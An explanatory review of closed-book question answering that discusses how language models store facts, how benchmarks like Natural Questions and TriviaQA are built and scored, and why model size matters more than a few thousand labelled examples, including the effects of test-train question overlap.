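# Stored knowledge, model size and labelled data in open-domain question answering

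## What is closed-book question answering, and what does the hypothesis claim?

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions on any subject without being given a passage that contains the answer. For example, a system asked "What is the capital of Micronesia?" must return "Palikir". *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) traces the task's original form to the annual TREC (Text REtrieval Conference) competitions, where systems searched large collections of documents for answers. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) defines the task more loosely, as taking a question and returning an answer, with the source of evidence left to whoever builds the system. One choice is to use no documents and rely on whatever a language model has absorbed from its training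 text.

### Open book and closed book

Reading comprehension is an easier, related task in which the system gets a paragraph along with the question and only has to pick out the right words. An open-book system has to find the paragraph itself. DrQA, built by Chen and colleagues, works in two steps. For the Micronesia question, a retriever would compare the words and word pairs in the question with those in about five million Wikipedia articles, giving rare words more weight, and return the five closest articles. A neural network called the reader would then estimate where in the paragraphs of those articles the answer is likely to begin and end, and output the highest-scoring stretch of text, which is "Palikir" if the system is correct.

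Lee and colleagues wrote the same division of labour as a sum:

S(b, s, q) = S_retr(b, q) + S_read(b, s, q)

Here q is the question, b is a block of text and s is a stretch of words inside that block. S_retr measures how relevant the block looks, S_read measures how well the stretch answers the question, and the system returns the stretch with the highest total score. The system can return "Palikir" even if it has never encountered the name, because it only has to recognise a sentence that names a capital.

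In the closed-book form, the model gets only the six words of the question and has to write "Palikir". The name comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the two forms to exams. A student may look things up in an open-book exam but has to have memorised the material for a closed-book one.

### How a fact gets into a model

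A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its parameters are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output, and training means adjusting them. T5, a family of Google models prominent in early work on this subject, ranges from 77 million to 11 billion parameters.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model works through a great deal of ordinary text and learns to predict parts of it from other parts. Many models predict each word from the words before it, so that the probability of a whole text is a product of one factor per word:

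p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1})

Training adjusts the parameters to make the words that actually occur in the text more probable. If "The capital of Micronesia is Palikir" appears often enough, "Palikir" becomes a likely continuation of the five words before it. T5 learns by a variant of this method, in which it fills gaps in the middle of a text. In an example from Roberts and colleagues, the model has to restore several words cut from a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. Nobody has to annotate the text, because the missing words are the correct answers. A model's parametric knowledge consists of the facts it can reproduce because training stored them in its parameters.

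Fine-tuning is further training on a specific task. For closed-book question answering, the model trains on labelled examples, which are questions paired with their correct answers. For instance, it reads "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?" and learns to produce the date. Labelled examples can also go in the prompt, before the user's question. In that case, the model's parameters don't change, and the examples only show it what kind of reply to give.

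### From knowledge bases to closed-book answers

Before researchers treated language models as stores of facts, they usually kept facts in a knowledge base, a database of triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Filling one from text takes a chain of programs that find the names, identify the person or place each name refers to, and extract the relation between them. Errors accumulate along the chain, and somebody has to decide in advance which relations the database will cover. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) proposed asking a pretrained model to complete "Dante was born in ___" instead. This needs no annotation and no fixed list of relations.

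To test the idea, Petroni and colleagues assembled LAMA, a collection of facts rewritten as sentences with one word missing. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the gap, and by their definition it knows a fact if it predicts the missing word correctly. Predictions can be hard to interpret, however. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large ranked Rome first and Florence, the right answer, second, with almost the same probability. It may partly know the fact, or it may only have learned that Italian composers come from large Italian cities. Petroni and colleagues warned that even correct completions might reflect which words tend to occur together, without any understanding of the sentences that state the fact. They also wrote only one template for each relation, and other wordings sometimes drew out more facts, so they regarded their scores as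 a lower bound on what the models know. LAMA also leaves out every answer longer than one word.

Roberts and colleagues moved from fill-in-the-blank sentences to real questions. BERT answers a question by marking a span in a text it has been given, so it needs a text to work from. T5 writes its output word by word and can answer from the question alone. They fine-tuned T5 on pairs of questions and answers, without the datasets' accompanying documents, and found that accuracy rose with model size. They acknowledged that an open-book system can usually show which passage it used, while a closed-book model gives no such indication and produces realistic-looking wrong answers when it is unsure. They also noted that pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

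### The questions and the scoring

Three datasets recur in this literature. The sizes below are for the open-domain versions that Lee and colleagues prepared, which keep the questions and answers but drop any accompanying documents. Models learn from the training questions, and researchers tune settings on the development questions and measure the final score on the test questions.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Training / development / test | Sample question | Answer |
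|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 79,168 / 8,757 / 3,610 | What color was John Wilkes Booth's hair? | jet-black |
| TriviaQA | Trivia and quiz-league websites | 78,785 / 8,837 / 11,313 | Which 1961 commando film did the Dodecanese Campaign inspire? (shortened) | The Guns of Navarone |
| WebQuestions | Google's search suggestions | 3,417 / 361 / 2,032 | What part of the atom did Chadwick discover? | neutron |

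*Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, takes its questions from searches of eight words or more that several people had made within a short time. Annotators spent an average of 80 seconds on each question, looking for the answer on a Wikipedia page. The full release has 307,373 training questions, but many have no short answer. The open-domain version keeps only those with an answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words).

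Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected the questions in *TriviaQA* from 14 websites. The main release has 95,956 question-answer pairs. The open-domain version draws on a larger, unfiltered release of 110,495 pairs.

The questions in WebQuestions come from Google's search suggestions. Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013), in *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*, started with "Where was Barack Obama born?", deleted parts of it, let Google suggest completions, and repeated this on the results until they had visited a million questions. They gave 100,000 of these to crowdworkers, who had to pick answers from Freebase, a knowledge base. This restriction produced some strange labels. The recorded answer to what James Madison is most famous for is "President of the United States", but Berant and colleagues would have preferred his authorship of the Bill of Rights. The finished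 dataset has 5,810 questions.

Lee and colleagues point out that people who type a question into Google mostly do not know the answer, while trivia writers do and put hints into the question. This difference matters when comparing scores. The full TriviaQA question about the film also mentions the Second World War, the Allied forces and the Aegean Sea, each of which may help a model produce the title.

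Two scores are in common use, both from Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, which introduced a reading-comprehension dataset. For exact match, a program puts the model's answer and the reference answers into lower case, strips out punctuation and articles, and counts the answer as right only if it then equals one of the references. The score is the percentage of right answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, then

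F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Where a question has several references, the best match counts, and the final figure is an average over all questions.

Roberts and colleagues give an example of a correct answer that scores poorly. The question is who plays Red in the television series *Orange Is the New Black*, and the reference answer is "kate mulgrew". T5 gave the actress's full name, "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew". The answer's exact match score is zero. One of its four words is in the reference, so precision is 1/4, and one of the reference's two words is in the answer, so recall is 1/2. This gives an F1 of 1/3.

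Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers to Natural Questions that had failed exact match. Twenty were correct but phrased differently from the reference. Another 20 were correct answers that the annotators had not listed, and 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article the asker had in mind. The other 93 were wrong. Exact match therefore understates closed-book accuracy. It probably understates open-book accuracy less, because open-book systems copy their answers from documents much like the ones the annotators used.

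### The hypothesis in three parts

Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, varied model size and the number of labelled examples together on a dozen tasks. The title describes what they found for tasks such as classification, multiple choice and reading comprehension. Closed-book question answering was the exception, and their account of it contains three claims:

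1. More labelled examples do not improve closed-book answers.
2. More parameters do.
3. The reason is that a correct answer depends on a fact that the model stored during pretraining.

They illustrate the reasoning with the capital of Micronesia. If the question comes with the options Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir, a model can rule out Rome and Tokyo, which are far more familiar as capitals, and guess between Palikir and Yaren, the capital of Nauru. Elimination works just as well on other questions, so a model can learn it from a modest number of examples. Without the options, elimination is useless. The model must produce "Palikir" itself, and it can't learn that name from seeing the capitals of a hundred other countries during fine-tuning.

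Kirstain and colleagues note one exception, which is that a model can learn the fact during fine-tuning if the training examples include the same question in other words. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) had already shown that the standard datasets contain such repetitions. A gain from extra examples therefore counts against the hypothesis only if it also appears on questions that the examples did not already answer.

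The three claims can fail separately. Kirstain and colleagues used between 32 and 2,048 examples, whereas the training sets of Natural Questions and TriviaQA hold nearly 80,000, so flat performance over the lower range does not rule out gains above it. Larger models might do better because they store more facts, or because they are better at working out what a question means. The explanation could also be wrong even if the pattern is real. A model might have stored the name of Micronesia's capital and still fail to produce it when the question is worded unlike anything in the pretraining text. The obstacle would then be recall, not storage, and labelled examples might help by training the model to retrieve what it has stored. Kirstain and colleagues' phrase "recalling specific information" fits either explanation.

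"Scale" needs similar care, because it can mean either the number of parameters or the amount of pretraining text. Of the models that Petroni and colleagues tested, fairseq-fconv has 324 million parameters and learned from 103 million words, while BERT-large has 340 million parameters and learned from 3.3 billion words, about 32 times as many. The hypothesis is about parameters. Developers often train bigger models on more text, and a comparison between such models cannot show whether the parameters or the text raised the score. The T5 models that Kirstain and colleagues compared, however, all learned from the same collection of web text.

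The hypothesis applies only to closed-book answering. Kirstain and colleagues did not let their models retrieve anything, and they expected results to differ with retrieval, because it replaces recall with finding a passage and picking the answer out of it, two tasks that a model can learn from examples. A small model with the article on Micronesia in its input does not need to have stored the name Palikir.

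## What happened when model size and labelled examples were varied together?

Before 2021, researchers studying how models learn from few examples usually varied either model size or the number of examples, but not both. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 models at many sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, but never gave them more than a few dozen examples. Others varied the number of examples but used a single model. Neither kind of experiment can show whether a few hundred more examples would improve performance as much as a larger model would. Kirstain and colleagues therefore trained models at every combination of four sizes and four amounts of labelled data.

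### The design

They used 12 datasets, three in each of four formats:

| Format | What the model receives | What it returns | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | A text | One label from a small fixed set, such as yes or no | RTE, SST-2, BoolQ |
| Extractive | A question and a passage | Words from the passage | SQuAD 2, HotpotQA, DROP |
| Multiple choice | A question and candidate answers | One of the candidates | ARC-Easy, PIQA, CommonsenseQA |
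| Closed-book | A question | An answer | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, SQuAD 1 |

SQuAD 1 is normally a reading-comprehension dataset, but here the model got its questions without the passages.

Kirstain and colleagues used T5 models with 77 million, 250 million, 800 million and 3 billion parameters. They chose version 1.1, whose pretraining includes no labelled data, so every labelled example came from the experiment itself. They trained the models on sets of 32, 128, 512 or 2,048 questions with answers. A small team could collect this many, since one person working at the pace of SQuAD's annotators, about a question a minute, would produce 480 examples in a working day.

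Results from small training sets vary a lot depending on which examples they happen to contain, so Kirstain and colleagues drew five random sets of each size and averaged the scores. They also trained on each set with eight combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Across 12 datasets, four model sizes and four training-set sizes, this makes 7,680 trained models.

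A quarter of each example set was used to choose among the settings, so the models trained on between 24 and 1,536 examples. They had plenty of time to learn these examples, since even the shorter runs, 512 steps of 32 examples each, passed through the largest set about ten times.

### What the scores showed

The table gives scores with the fewest examples (32) and then with the most (2,048). Scores are accuracy for SST-2 and CommonsenseQA and F1 for the others.

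| Dataset | 77M | 250M | 800M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (classification) | 65.4 → 88.0 | 73.0 → 92.9 | 84.5 → 95.1 | 82.3 → 96.0 |
| SQuAD 2 (extractive) | 37.2 → 51.1 | 34.7 → 59.8 | 39.4 → 78.9 | 56.4 → 84.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 21.4 → 36.0 | 26.0 → 54.5 | 41.7 → 72.7 | 52.4 → 78.5 |
| Natural Questions (closed-book) | 1.9 → 4.4 | 5.3 → 7.5 | 10.6 → 12.0 | 15.4 → 16.0 |
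| TriviaQA (closed-book) | 4.8 → 5.7 | 10.3 → 9.6 | 17.7 → 17.1 | 26.2 → 25.2 |
| SQuAD 1 (closed-book) | 3.3 → 5.0 | 7.9 → 9.0 | 11.1 → 13.0 | 15.4 → 15.7 |

On TriviaQA, the score changed by no more than one point between 32 and 2,048 labelled examples at any model size, and three of the four models scored slightly lower with 2,048 examples than with 32. Model size made a large difference. Kirstain and colleagues write that performance approximately doubled from the 250-million-parameter model to the 800-million one, and again to the 3-billion one, but the increases in their table are somewhat smaller. Averaged over the four training-set sizes, F1 rose from about 10 to 18 to 27, or by factors of 1.7 and 1.5.

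The pattern is a little less clear on Natural Questions. The smallest model more than doubled its score, but all of that gain came between 32 and 128 examples. The gain also shrank as model size increased, from 2.5 points for the smallest model to 0.6 for the largest.

In the other three formats, extra examples could make up for having fewer parameters. On SQuAD 2, the 800-million-parameter model scored 78.9 with 2,048 examples, roughly matching the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 77.7 with 512. The smaller model had about a quarter of the parameters and four times the examples. On TriviaQA, with the same numbers of examples, the smaller model scored much lower than the larger one, 17.1 compared with 27.5.

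The finding about size also holds for more recent small models. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that closed-book accuracy rises clearly with size in the nanochat series of models, on both Natural Questions and SQuAD.

### An 800-million-parameter model against GPT-3

Kirstain and colleagues also compared their 800-million-parameter model with GPT-3, which has over 200 times as many parameters. GPT-3 received at most 64 examples, all in the prompt. This comparison uses exact match for the two closed-book datasets, so those scores are lower than the F1 scores given earlier.

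| Dataset | T5, 32 examples | T5, 128 | T5, 512 | T5, 2,048 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 68.2 | 72.9 | 79.1 | 86.3 | 72.9 |
| BoolQ | 65.0 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| SQuAD 2 | 39.4 | 55.3 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 69.8 |
| DROP | 23.8 | 26.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| Natural Questions | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 71.2 |

Another 96 labelled examples raised the small model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, from 65.0 to 77.0, half a point below GPT-3. The small model was still 60 points behind GPT-3 on TriviaQA after another 2,016 examples.

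This comparison is much less controlled than the one among T5 models. GPT-3 was trained on different text, and its parameters did not change when it was given the examples. Its lead on TriviaQA therefore can't be attributed to model size alone.

GPT-3's own scores also qualify the claim that labels do nothing for closed-book answers. Brown and colleagues tested it with no examples, with one, and with a few dozen:

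| Dataset | No examples | One example | A few dozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |

Accuracy doubled on Natural Questions and nearly tripled on WebQuestions. An experiment that starts at 32 examples misses most of this rise. DeepMind's Gopher models improved similarly. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that a 7.1-billion-parameter model went from 19.9% to 31.1% on TriviaQA when given a single example.

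One example contains one answer, so it can't have taught the model the facts behind an 11-point gain. It more likely showed the model what an answer should look like. *Scaling Language Models* notes that Gopher tends to add extra information, which causes the scoring to reject many correct answers. Brown and colleagues suspect a similar problem with WebQuestions, whose questions or answers may be in a style that was rare in GPT-3's training data. These gains are consistent with the facts coming from pretraining, but they mean that labels stop helping only after the model has learned how to reply. A few dozen examples seem to be enough for that.

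### The same questions in another format

Besides format, the 12 datasets differ in who wrote the questions, why they wrote them, and how difficult the questions are. To isolate the effect of format, Kirstain and colleagues converted some datasets from one format to another.

The researchers first deleted the candidate answers from the input in the three multiple-choice datasets. They scored both versions the same way, taking the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the only difference was whether the model could see the options. Accuracy rose with both model size and the number of labelled examples when the options were visible, but almost only with model size when they were hidden.

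They then did the reverse and put Natural Questions into three forms, keeping only questions whose answer is a named entity, such as a person or a place. The extractive form gives the model the question and a passage that contains the answer. The multiple-choice form lists the answer with other entities of the same type from that passage. The closed-book form gives only the question. In all three, the model writes its answer word by word and is scored with F1.

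When the number of labelled examples increased from 32 to 2,048, the 800-million-parameter model's score rose from 64.6 to 79.4 in the extractive form, from 55.2 to 70.3 in the multiple-choice form and from 9.6 to 11.8 in the closed-book form. The extra examples therefore raised scores on the same questions by about 15 points when the input contained the answer, and by about two points when it did not.

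Even that two-point gain may overstate what the model learned in general. Kirstain and colleagues found that 11.7% of the test answers also occurred in the 2,048-example training sets, compared with 8.5% for the original version of Natural Questions. They attribute the gain to this overlap.

### Working out the relative importance of size and examples

To compare the two factors across datasets, Kirstain and colleagues fitted a straight-line model to each dataset's 16 scores:

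y = α_m x_m + α_d x_d + b

Here y is the score, x_m is the model size, numbered 1 to 4 from smallest to largest, and x_d is the number of examples, numbered in the same way. The coefficient α_m is the average number of points gained per step up in size, α_d is the average gain per step up in examples, and b is a constant. The relative importance of size is then

I_m = |α_m| / (|α_m| + |α_d|)

A value of 0.5 means that a step in size and a step in examples matter equally, and 1 means that only size matters. The closed-book form of Natural Questions can serve as a worked example. These are its published F1 scores, with averages added:

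| Examples | 77M | 250M | 800M | 3B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 9.6 | 14.7 | 7.50 |
| 128 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 7.95 |
| 512 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 8.90 |
| 2,048 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 10.08 |
| Average | 2.35 | 5.65 | 10.60 | 15.83 | |

Every size occurs with every number of examples, so the best-fitting slopes depend only on the averages:

α_m = [1.5 × (15.83 − 2.35) + 0.5 × (10.60 − 5.65)] / 5 ≈ 4.54

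α_d = [1.5 × (10.08 − 7.50) + 0.5 × (8.90 − 7.95)] / 5 ≈ 0.87

I_m = 4.54 / (4.54 + 0.87) ≈ 0.84

The same arithmetic on the other two grids gives:

| Form of Natural Questions | Points per step in size | Points per step in examples | I_m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| Extractive | 8.3 | 3.6 | 0.70 |
| Multiple choice | 10.7 | 6.8 | 0.61 |

Kirstain and colleagues report values of 0.9 or above for the three original closed-book datasets and between 0.4 and 0.7 for most of the others.

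I_m measures a share, so a high value doesn't mean that size added many points. Size added fewer points in the closed-book form than in either of the others, and its share is high there only because examples added so little. The value also depends on the spacing of the steps. Each step in examples is a factor of four, while each step in size is a factor of between 3.2 and 3.75.

The straight-line model also misses cases where size and examples work only in combination. The clearest case is PIQA, a multiple-choice test of physical common sense with two options per question. With 32 examples, all four models scored between 52 and 56, barely above the 50 expected from guessing. With 2,048 examples, the smallest model scored only 57.3, but the largest reached 81.1. The formula gives PIQA an I_m of 0.50, which implies that each factor contributed half, although neither raised scores much without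 the other.

A later study of fine-tuning, *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024), uses a formula that multiplies the two factors:

loss = A / (X^α · D_f^β) + E

The loss measures prediction error, D_f is the amount of fine-tuning data, X is another factor such as model size, and A, E, α and β are constants fitted to each dataset. The constants varied widely between tasks and datasets. Kirstain and colleagues' result corresponds to a β close to zero for closed-book questions, at least between 32 and 2,048 examples.

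### Why elimination transfers and facts do not

Kirstain and colleagues' explanation is that when a change of format removes information from the input, the model must supply that information from its parameters. In the Palikir example, listing the options lets the model eliminate wrong answers, a method that carries over to other questions. Extractive questions also allow elimination, because the model can rule out most stretches of a passage as answers to a "where" question, leaving a handful of place names. A closed-book question provides no candidates to eliminate, and a fact learned from one example doesn't answer the next question.

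They point out a practical consequence of this explanation. A few hundred labels can improve a small model if the closed-book task is recast so that the answer is somewhere in the input. Systems that retrieve a passage before answering recast the task in this way.

Later experiments confirm that models can learn to exploit answer options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the options of multiple-choice tests without showing it the questions. On new items from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, it picked the right option 39% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, against 10% for guessing. Before fine-tuning, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options alone, so the labelled examples added 18 points.

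That model probably learned something cruder than the elimination in the Palikir example. Many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro come from another language model, and they seem to differ from the right ones in ways a classifier can detect. Chandak and colleagues also caution that a model that sees the question too does not necessarily rely on such clues. Their results show that strategies based on the options can transfer between questions, but not that T5 used the strategy Kirstain and colleagues had in mind.

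### How much information the examples carry

A few thousand labelled examples can't add much to a model's store of facts because their answers contain little information. Joshi and colleagues report 40,478 different answers in the main release of TriviaQA. If all were equally likely, identifying one would take log₂ 40,478 ≈ 15.3 bits, so the answers to 2,048 questions carry about 31,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. This rough estimate leaves out the wording of the questions, but it gives the right order of magnitude for what the labels add.

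A pretrained model can hold far more information than the labels supply. If the 800-million-parameter model stored just one bit of factual information per parameter, an assumption made here only for scale, it would hold 800 million bits, about 25,000 times as much. Even a model that memorised every training answer would benefit only on test questions about the same facts. In the original Natural Questions, 8.5% of test answers occur in the largest training sets. The share of test questions about facts covered in training must be smaller, since "France" can be the answer to many unrelated questions.

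A model may need very little information to learn how to use the knowledge it already stores. *LIMA* (2023) builds on this idea and cites Kirstain and colleagues for it. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and the LIMA team collected only 1,000.

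Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the idea into something measurable. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with parameters θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score δ with the model's help:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The length of the program P includes any prompt, fine-tuning data or extra parameters it contains. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues studied models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, a program of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, was enough for strong performance.

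They did not test closed-book question answering, but their definition shows why it should be different. The score is an average over all the questions someone might ask, not just the ones in a test set. For facts the model has not stored, the program would have to contain the answers, at about 15 bits each plus the bits needed to match each answer to its question, so its length would grow with the number of missing facts. For facts the model has stored but doesn't produce, a short program might be enough.

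The count doesn't show which of these describes the T5 models. *Bits That Count* proposes excess description length, a measure of how much information a model absorbs during fine-tuning, to distinguish learning something new from learning to express knowledge the model already stored. Adaptation also doesn't always take so little information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that models fresh from pretraining often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores.

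### Missing facts or a harder format?

Deleting the answer options forces the model to supply the answer from its parameters and prevents it from comparing a right answer with wrong ones. Kirstain and colleagues base their explanation on the first effect, but their PIQA result suggests that the second also matters.

In *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to write a practical goal, a solution that works and a similar one that does not. For the goal of making an outdoor pillow, one solution is to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, and the other is to do the same with a tin can. In about 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. Most of the answers aren't single facts that a model could look up, like the name of a capital, and Bisk and colleagues point out that people rarely write such things down. Yet labelled examples stopped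 helping on PIQA too once the answer options were removed.

The model needs the same knowledge from pretraining, such as that bags inflate and cans don't, whether or not the input includes the options. The words "tin can" in the input don't supply the fact that cans are rigid. With the options included, 2,048 labelled examples raised the 3-billion-parameter model from 56.2 to 81.1, so it apparently had much of the relevant knowledge already, and the labels trained it to apply that knowledge. Some of the gain could come from stylistic clues of the kind Chandak and colleagues exploited, although Bisk and colleagues had filtered the dataset to remove them. If most of the gain doesn't come from such clues, a lack of stored knowledge can't explain why labels did nothing for the same questions without the options.

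The training method may be part of the explanation. Bisk and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 124 to 355 million parameters, giving them each solution in a separate input. Training compared the two solutions' scores and raised the correct one's score relative to the other's. The models reached between 66.8% and 77.1% accuracy. A T5 model trained only on the goal and the correct solution is not trained on the wrong solution. The comparison between the studies is imperfect, since Bisk and colleagues used over 16,000 training items, but it suggests that labels can help even when the two solutions are not shown together, as long as training contrasts them.

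GPT-3's scores on PIQA show that the flat pattern isn't limited to weak models. With prompts that didn't list the answer options, it scored 80.5% with no examples, 80.5% with one and 82.8% with a few dozen. Brown and colleagues suspect that some of the test was in GPT-3's training text, which would affect how high the scores were more than how little they changed as examples were added.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, separated knowledge from format in a larger set of 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points for the same amount of pretraining computation. The lead disappeared when they fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. It also disappeared without fine-tuning when they stopped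 listing the options and took the most probable answer instead, as Kirstain and colleagues had done. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concluded that the newer models were mostly better at handling multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

Before fine-tuning, the older models' accuracy on MMLU began to rise above chance at about the computation used for a model of 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, this fell to about the computation used for a 410-million-parameter model. Labels therefore probably helped T5 in the multiple-choice format partly by teaching it how to choose from a list. Closed-book questions have no list, so labels can't help in this way, whether or not the model has stored the answer.

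The experiment's range also limits the conclusion. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, the largest example set was under 3% of the full training sets for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and no closed-book score exceeded 27.5. Labels that train a model to retrieve its stored facts help only if it has stored enough of them, and these models may have stored too few for the benefit to show. If so, the benefit should begin to appear as the models grow, but on Natural Questions the largest model gained the least from labels.

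## Why do full training sets score higher than a few thousand examples?

The flat scores between 32 and 2,048 labelled examples seem to conflict with an earlier result. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned the 800-million-parameter T5 model on 2,048 examples from Natural Questions, and it reached an exact match score of 6.3. Roberts and colleagues had fine-tuned the same pretrained model, which they call T5.1.1-Large, on the full training set of about 79,000 examples, and it scored 27.3. On TriviaQA, the corresponding scores are 10.7 and 28.5.

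Over this range, the number of labelled examples seems to matter more than the number of parameters. With the full training set, the 250-million-parameter T5 scored 25.7 exact match on Natural Questions. The 3-billion-parameter T5 had an F1 of 16.0 after training on 2,048 examples. Exact match can't exceed F1, so its exact match score was at most 16.0.

The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their models differently. Roberts and colleagues used a constant learning rate of 0.001 and ran 20,000 steps on batches of 196,608 tokens. They held out 10% of the training set and kept the version that scored best on it. Kirstain and colleagues used much smaller batches and lower learning rates that fell during training, and kept the version with the lowest loss on at most a few hundred held-out examples. These differences may account for some of the 21-point gap, but training time probably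 doesn't. In Roberts and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the held-out questions typically stopped rising after a few hundred steps, and Kirstain and colleagues' models also trained long enough to learn their examples.

### Repeated questions

A larger training set is also more likely to contain reworded versions of the test questions. The standard datasets were split at random, and many of their questions occur twice in slightly different words, though none occurs twice in identical words. Lewis and colleagues measured how often a test question has a reworded version in the training set.

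They drew 1,000 test questions at random from each of three datasets. For each question, a program listed up to 50 training questions with the same or a similar answer, and three expert annotators marked any with the same meaning and the same answer. Two annotators independently checked 100 of the test questions and agreed on 93. The program also counted how many test answers appear as the answer to any training question.

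| Dataset | Test questions with a twin in training | Test answers that occur in training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

Most twins are easy to recognise. One test question asks who played Pink in "Pink Floyd The Wall", and its twin asks who played Pink in the movie "The Wall". In a sample of 100 pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, 14 required some ability to recognise a paraphrase, and 5 were harder. In one of the harder pairs, one question asks for the North Sea island where St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived, and the other describes an island with the same name as a folk-rock band, where Aidan founded a monastery.

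Small training sets contain few of these twins. In Natural Questions, a repeated test question has 2.8 twins on average, so a random 2,048 of the 79,168 training questions should include a twin for at most

0.325 × 2.8 × 2,048 / 79,168 ≈ 2.4%

of the test questions. Going from 2,048 examples to the full set therefore raises the share of test questions that the labels already answer from about 2% to about 33%.

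### Where the points come from

Lewis and colleagues then scored existing models separately on three groups of test questions: those with a twin in training, those that are new but whose answer occurs in training, and those whose answer does not occur in training at all. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are a model's scores on these groups, its total on Natural Questions should be about

0.325 s₁ + 0.311 s₂ + 0.364 s₃

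The second weight is the share of questions with a known answer (63.6%) minus the share with a twin (32.5%). The table gives each score, followed in brackets by the points it adds to the total. BART here is BART-large, a model with about 400 million parameters that writes its answers word by word, as T5 does.

| Natural Questions test questions | BART | T5-11B | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
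| Twin in training | 67.6 (22.0) | 77.2 (25.1) | 69.4 (22.6) |
| New question, answer occurs in training | 10.2 (3.2) | 22.2 (6.9) | 7.0 (2.2) |
| Answer does not occur in training | 0.8 (0.3) | 9.4 (3.4) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Sum of contributions | 25.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| Reported total | 26.5 | 36.6 | 26.7 |

Test questions that repeat training questions account for about 22 of BART's 26.5 points and 25 of T5-11B's 36.6. Adding the points from repeated questions to those from the rest gives totals a point or two below the reported scores, because the share of repeated questions is estimated from 1,000 of the 3,610 test questions.

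The last column shows that a system can roughly match BART by only repeating answers from its training set. The nearest-neighbour system uses a neural network that compares meaning to find the training question most similar to the test question, then returns that question's answer. It scored 26.7 on Natural Questions against BART's 26.5, and 28.9 on TriviaQA against BART's 26.7, but was one point behind on WebQuestions. A simpler version that compares only words, with no training, scored 22.2 on Natural Questions.

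Repetition could also account for most of the gap between 6.3 and 27.3. Lewis and colleagues did not score T5.1.1-Large on the separate groups, but we can assume for illustration that it answered 6% of the repeated questions after 2,048 examples, the same as its overall score, and 70% after full training, a little more than BART. The gain would then be 0.325 × (70 − 6) ≈ 21 points, which is the whole gap. The fit is partly luck. Questions that many people ask tend to be about well-known facts, so the model probably had more than 6% of those answers stored beforehand, and the differences in training method must also have had some effect.

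### Where the larger model gains

T5-11B has about 27 times as many parameters as BART and scores 10 points higher. By the same arithmetic, about 3 of those points come from repeated questions and 7 from new ones. Most of its advantage is therefore on questions whose answers are not in the training labels, as the hypothesis predicts.

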